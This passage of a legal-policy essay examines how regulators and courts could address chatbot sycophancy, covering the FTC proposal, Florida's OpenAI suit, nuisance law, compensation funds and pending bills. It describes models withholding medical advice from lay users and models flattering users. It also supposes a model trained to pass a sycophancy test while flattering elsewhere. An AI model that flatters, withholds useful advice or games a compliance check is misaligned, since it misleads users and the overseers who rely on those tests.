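The FTC is mainly targeting state AI laws. President Trump ordered the agency to address state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs", and the FTC (2026) singled out Colorado's AI Act when it announced the proposal. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson asked the public about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

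Sycophancy also fits poorly with a theory about intentional steering. The FTC mostly excuses "hallucinations", in which a model makes up facts, because they result from technical limitations. A company may not have intended its model to flatter people, since training on human approval can produce flattery by itself. The company's position would be weaker if it had measured the flattery before release and kept it because users liked it.

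A company could also avoid a deception claim by disclosing the bias prominently. A notice above the chat window saying "This assistant tends to agree with you" might satisfy the FTC, but the advice could remain just as biased. Users often fail to notice flattery, so a general warning probably wouldn't help them correct for it in a particular answer.

EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC an "arbiter" of which AI answers are accurate enough. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), EPIC objected that an agency can't override state laws with a policy statement, which the law firm BCLP (2026) describes as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The statement was still a proposal at the end of August 2026.

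### The states' letter and Florida's lawsuit

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies to demand better safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) reports that they called sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users, and warned that such outputs might break existing state laws. Inside Investigator describes the letter as a threat of civil and criminal prosecution. But a court would still have to decide whether excessive agreement counts as manipulation.

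James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, signed the letter. On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). The suit also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its ten claims include four of deceptive and unfair practices and one of public nuisance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*.

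The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's marketing with ChatGPT's errors. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm without mentioning that it could be wrong. Florida could win on this theory without showing that any farmer lost a crop. The state also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users talking "regardless of the truth", which is close to a complaint about sycophancy. However, much of the suit is about suicide, violence and children rather than ordinary bad advice.

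So far the lawsuit has mostly been about which court should hear it. OpenAI moved it to federal court in July, but a federal judge sent it back to state court, Dickerson reported in September (*Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. As of early December 2026, the court did not appear to have ruled on that request or on whether OpenAI is liable.

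### Ordering a franker chatbot

An order to stop flattering people is harder to write than an order against deceptive marketing, which a company can obey by changing its advertisements. Nippon wants a court to forbid OpenAI to practise law in Illinois, and Stanford Law School points out that a judge would have to specify which answers ChatGPT must refuse, in what contexts, and how to measure compliance. Judges may be reluctant to do this. PPC Land (2026) reports that Judge Bryan Biedscheid in New Mexico refused to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, although he ordered other safeguards for children.

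A court could use the test of preference sensitivity to set a measurable standard for sycophancy. For example, it could order that, over 1,000 questions about money and health, the model endorse a plan at most five percentage points more often for a hopeful user than for a neutral one. In the investor's rerun, the gap was 30 points. An independent tester could check compliance every month without knowing what any user decided.

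The company might train its model to pass the test and leave it flattering everywhere else, so the tester would have to keep the questions secret and change them often. A model could also pass by endorsing nothing, so the order would have to count refusals against the model and require it to respond to the facts. A company would probably challenge such an order as interference with speech, for the reasons EFF gave against the FTC.

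### Does flattery pollute anything?

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares. Blocking a road and polluting a harbour are traditional examples. The government can sue to have the nuisance removed, or "abated", and may make the wrongdoer pay for the removal.

Ten California cities and counties used this theory against companies that had made lead paint. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeal court held three companies responsible because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous to children. The local governments didn't have to show whose paint was in which house, only that the companies' promotion had been a substantial factor in creating the hazard across the community. The trial judge had ordered the companies to put $1.15 billion into a fund to inspect homes and make them safe. The appeal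 court limited the order to homes built before 1951, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. That money was for cleaning up houses, and poisoned children would have had to bring their own claims for damages.

In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court rejected a similar theory for opioids. It reversed a trial judge's order that Johnson & Johnson pay $465 million because its marketing of opioid painkillers had contributed to an epidemic of addiction. The court held that product liability law, not nuisance law, should deal with harm from lawful products, and that the company had no control over its pills once it had sold them. The judges also worried about where such liability would end, and asked whether fast food companies would have to pay for obesity.

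An AI company would have trouble arguing that it lacks control over its chatbot, because it runs the chatbot on its own computers and can change the model overnight. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has much less control over what happens next.

The harder problem is identifying a public right. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an earlier edition of the American summary of tort law, illustrates the difference between public and private rights with a polluted stream. The pollution is a public nuisance if it kills the fish in a navigable stream where everybody may fish, but not merely because it stops a hundred landowners from using the water on their land. Rhode Island's highest court relied on this distinction in 2008 when it rejected a nuisance claim over lead paint, reasoning that a child's right not to be poisoned at home is private. The California court thought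 the community had a shared interest in safe housing.

The 23,000 people who lost money in a friend's business are like the landowners. Each had a right to her own savings, and adding up private losses does not produce a public loss. A state could argue that sycophancy damages something people share, such as their ability to deliberate together or to trust a common source of information. That is a plausible description of the harm, but courts have not generally recognised a public right to frank advice. The same argument could also make newspapers liable for public nuisance when they tell readers what they like to hear.

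Public health is a more promising basis. In August 2026, Judge Biedscheid held that Meta had "substantially contributed" to a public nuisance (MLex, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million to fund mental health remedies*, 2026). *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that he compared the company's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to pollution from those factories. He ordered Meta to put $567 million into a five-year fund, on top of the jury's penalty. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likens this to paying for an environmental cleanup, since the money goes to screening, treatment and education rather than to damages.

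A state could make a similar argument if chatbots encouraged many people to stop taking their medicine, because it could cite strokes and hospital bills as harm. If they encouraged bad investments, it is unclear what a court would order a company to clean up. Replacing the model would end the nuisance, and refunding past losses would in effect be compensation.

### Paying without proof of cause

A compensation fund can pay people directly by replacing proof of causation with rules about who qualifies. Congress did this for people exposed to fallout from the Nevada bomb tests, whose lawsuit against the government had failed. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties downwind of the tests for at least two years in the relevant period and later developed one of the listed cancers. Claimants didn't have to estimate their dose or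 show that fallout had caused the disease. The law expired in 2024, but Congress revived it in 2025 and raised the payment to $100,000.

Asbestos trusts apply similar rules with private money. When a company goes bankrupt because of asbestos claims, US law lets it put assets into a trust that takes over its liability to present and future victims. A claimant submits a diagnosis and evidence of exposure to the company's products, such as having worked at a listed site, and the trust pays a scheduled amount. The claimant doesn't have to prove that this company's fibres started the cancer. But the money may have to last for decades, so a trust may pay only part of a claim's value. The manufacturer Johns-Manville's trust valued a mesothelioma claim at $350,000 and for a time paid only 5% of that, or $17,500.

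| Fund | Injury that qualifies | Exposure that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos trusts | Mesothelioma and other listed diseases | Work with or near the company's products |
| Radiation compensation | A listed cancer | Living in a listed area during the tests |
| A fund for biased advice | Losing money, or some other bad outcome | Unclear, because using the chatbot is not enough |

Mesothelioma is a signature injury of asbestos because it rarely occurs without asbestos exposure. Bad advice has no signature injury, since people who invest in a friend's business can lose money for many reasons. Leukaemia isn't a signature injury of radiation either, so the radiation scheme pays some people whose cancers had other causes. Congress could accept that because a list of cancers and counties limited the number of claims. A scheme for bad advice couldn't limit claims this way, because the list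 of bad decisions would be endless.

Exposure is also difficult to define. Account records show how much someone used a chatbot, but that person might have received hundreds of frank answers and one flattering one. Under a separate US scheme for nuclear weapons workers, officials estimate a worker's radiation dose and, for many cancers, calculate the probability that it caused the disease, resolving scientific uncertainty generously in the worker's favour. Flattery has no unit of measurement that would allow a similar calculation.

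A fund for advice could also encourage people to take the risks it covers, whereas the $100,000 paid by radiation schemes doesn't encourage anyone to get cancer. Someone considering a risky investment could first ask a chatbot for encouragement, then keep the reply to support a claim if they lost money.

A narrow fund might still work after a known failure. Suppose a company discovers that, for ten days, one version of its model gave patients replies saying they could safely stop taking insulin. The fund could pay anyone who received such a reply and went to hospital with a diabetic emergency within a month. The emergency would serve as the signature injury and the saved reply as the measure of exposure. These people would also have the best chance of winning in court.

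### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act would make it easier to sue over chatbots but would not change the causation requirement much. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and allow federal claims for defective design and failure to warn. The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, so the investor's claim would no longer fail just because her loss was purely financial. Attorneys general could sue as well. But private claimants would still have to prove that the defect caused their harm, which the investor could not do at 13%. The bill did not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

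The SAFE AI Act is at an even earlier stage. It was still a discussion draft in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That might cover an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer, but it seems a poor fit for the investor, who asked for the advice and acted on it herself. Nippon is at least a third party, but Dela Torre, not ChatGPT, filed the motions.

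### When fear of liability makes advice worse

A company that fears liability may make its chatbot less useful. Gringras's *Defensive AI* draws on a study in which six leading models withheld medical information from ordinary people but gave it to anyone who appeared to be a doctor. Gringras describes a patient with persistent headaches, failing peripheral vision and unexplained weight loss. The chatbot tells her that headaches are common and that screens cause eye strain. When a doctor enters the same symptoms, it suggests a pituitary tumour and recommends a brain scan.

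The study is evidence that models withhold useful advice, but it doesn't show why. Gringras attributes the pattern partly to companies' wish to avoid lawsuits. Companies might also have trained their models to be cautious because they worried about frightening people, or because human raters preferred gentle answers.

There is better evidence that liability affects doctors. In a 1996 study of elderly American heart patients, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that state laws directly limiting malpractice liability reduced hospital spending by 5 to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. So some of the care doctors gave under threat of lawsuits seems to have done little for patients. This is only a rough guide to how chatbot companies would respond, because doctors can protect themselves by ordering extra tests, while a company would more likely make its chatbot say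 less.

In the savings example, liability would prevent 3,000 bad choices if it led the company to remove the bias, but would cause 3,000 more if it led the company to stop discussing investments. On these figures, the threat of liability would reduce bad choices on average only if companies were more likely to fix the advice than to withdraw it. People harmed by the loss of advice would be as hard to identify as those harmed by flattery, and even less likely to sue, because they would have no saved conversation showing the advice they missed.

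Gringras replies that withholding is not legally safe either. Under an American rule, someone who starts to help without a duty to do so must take reasonable care. A chatbot that falsely reassures a sick woman may leave her worse off than silence would, because she stops worrying and doesn't see a doctor. The franker answer that the same model gives to doctors is also good evidence that the company could have offered a better design. The FTC's proposal also gives companies some reason not to withhold information, since it treats undisclosed changes to answers as potentially deceptive even when a company makes them to avoid liability under state law.

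How cautious liability makes companies also depends on what it punishes. If a company has to pay whenever a user's decision turns out badly, its safest policy is to avoid giving advice. If it has to pay when its model changes an answer to please the user, refusing to answer protects it less, particularly if the regulator also measures refusals. Public enforcement has an advantage here because a regulator can examine the whole range of a model's answers, while a court in a private suit mostly sees the advice that went wrong.
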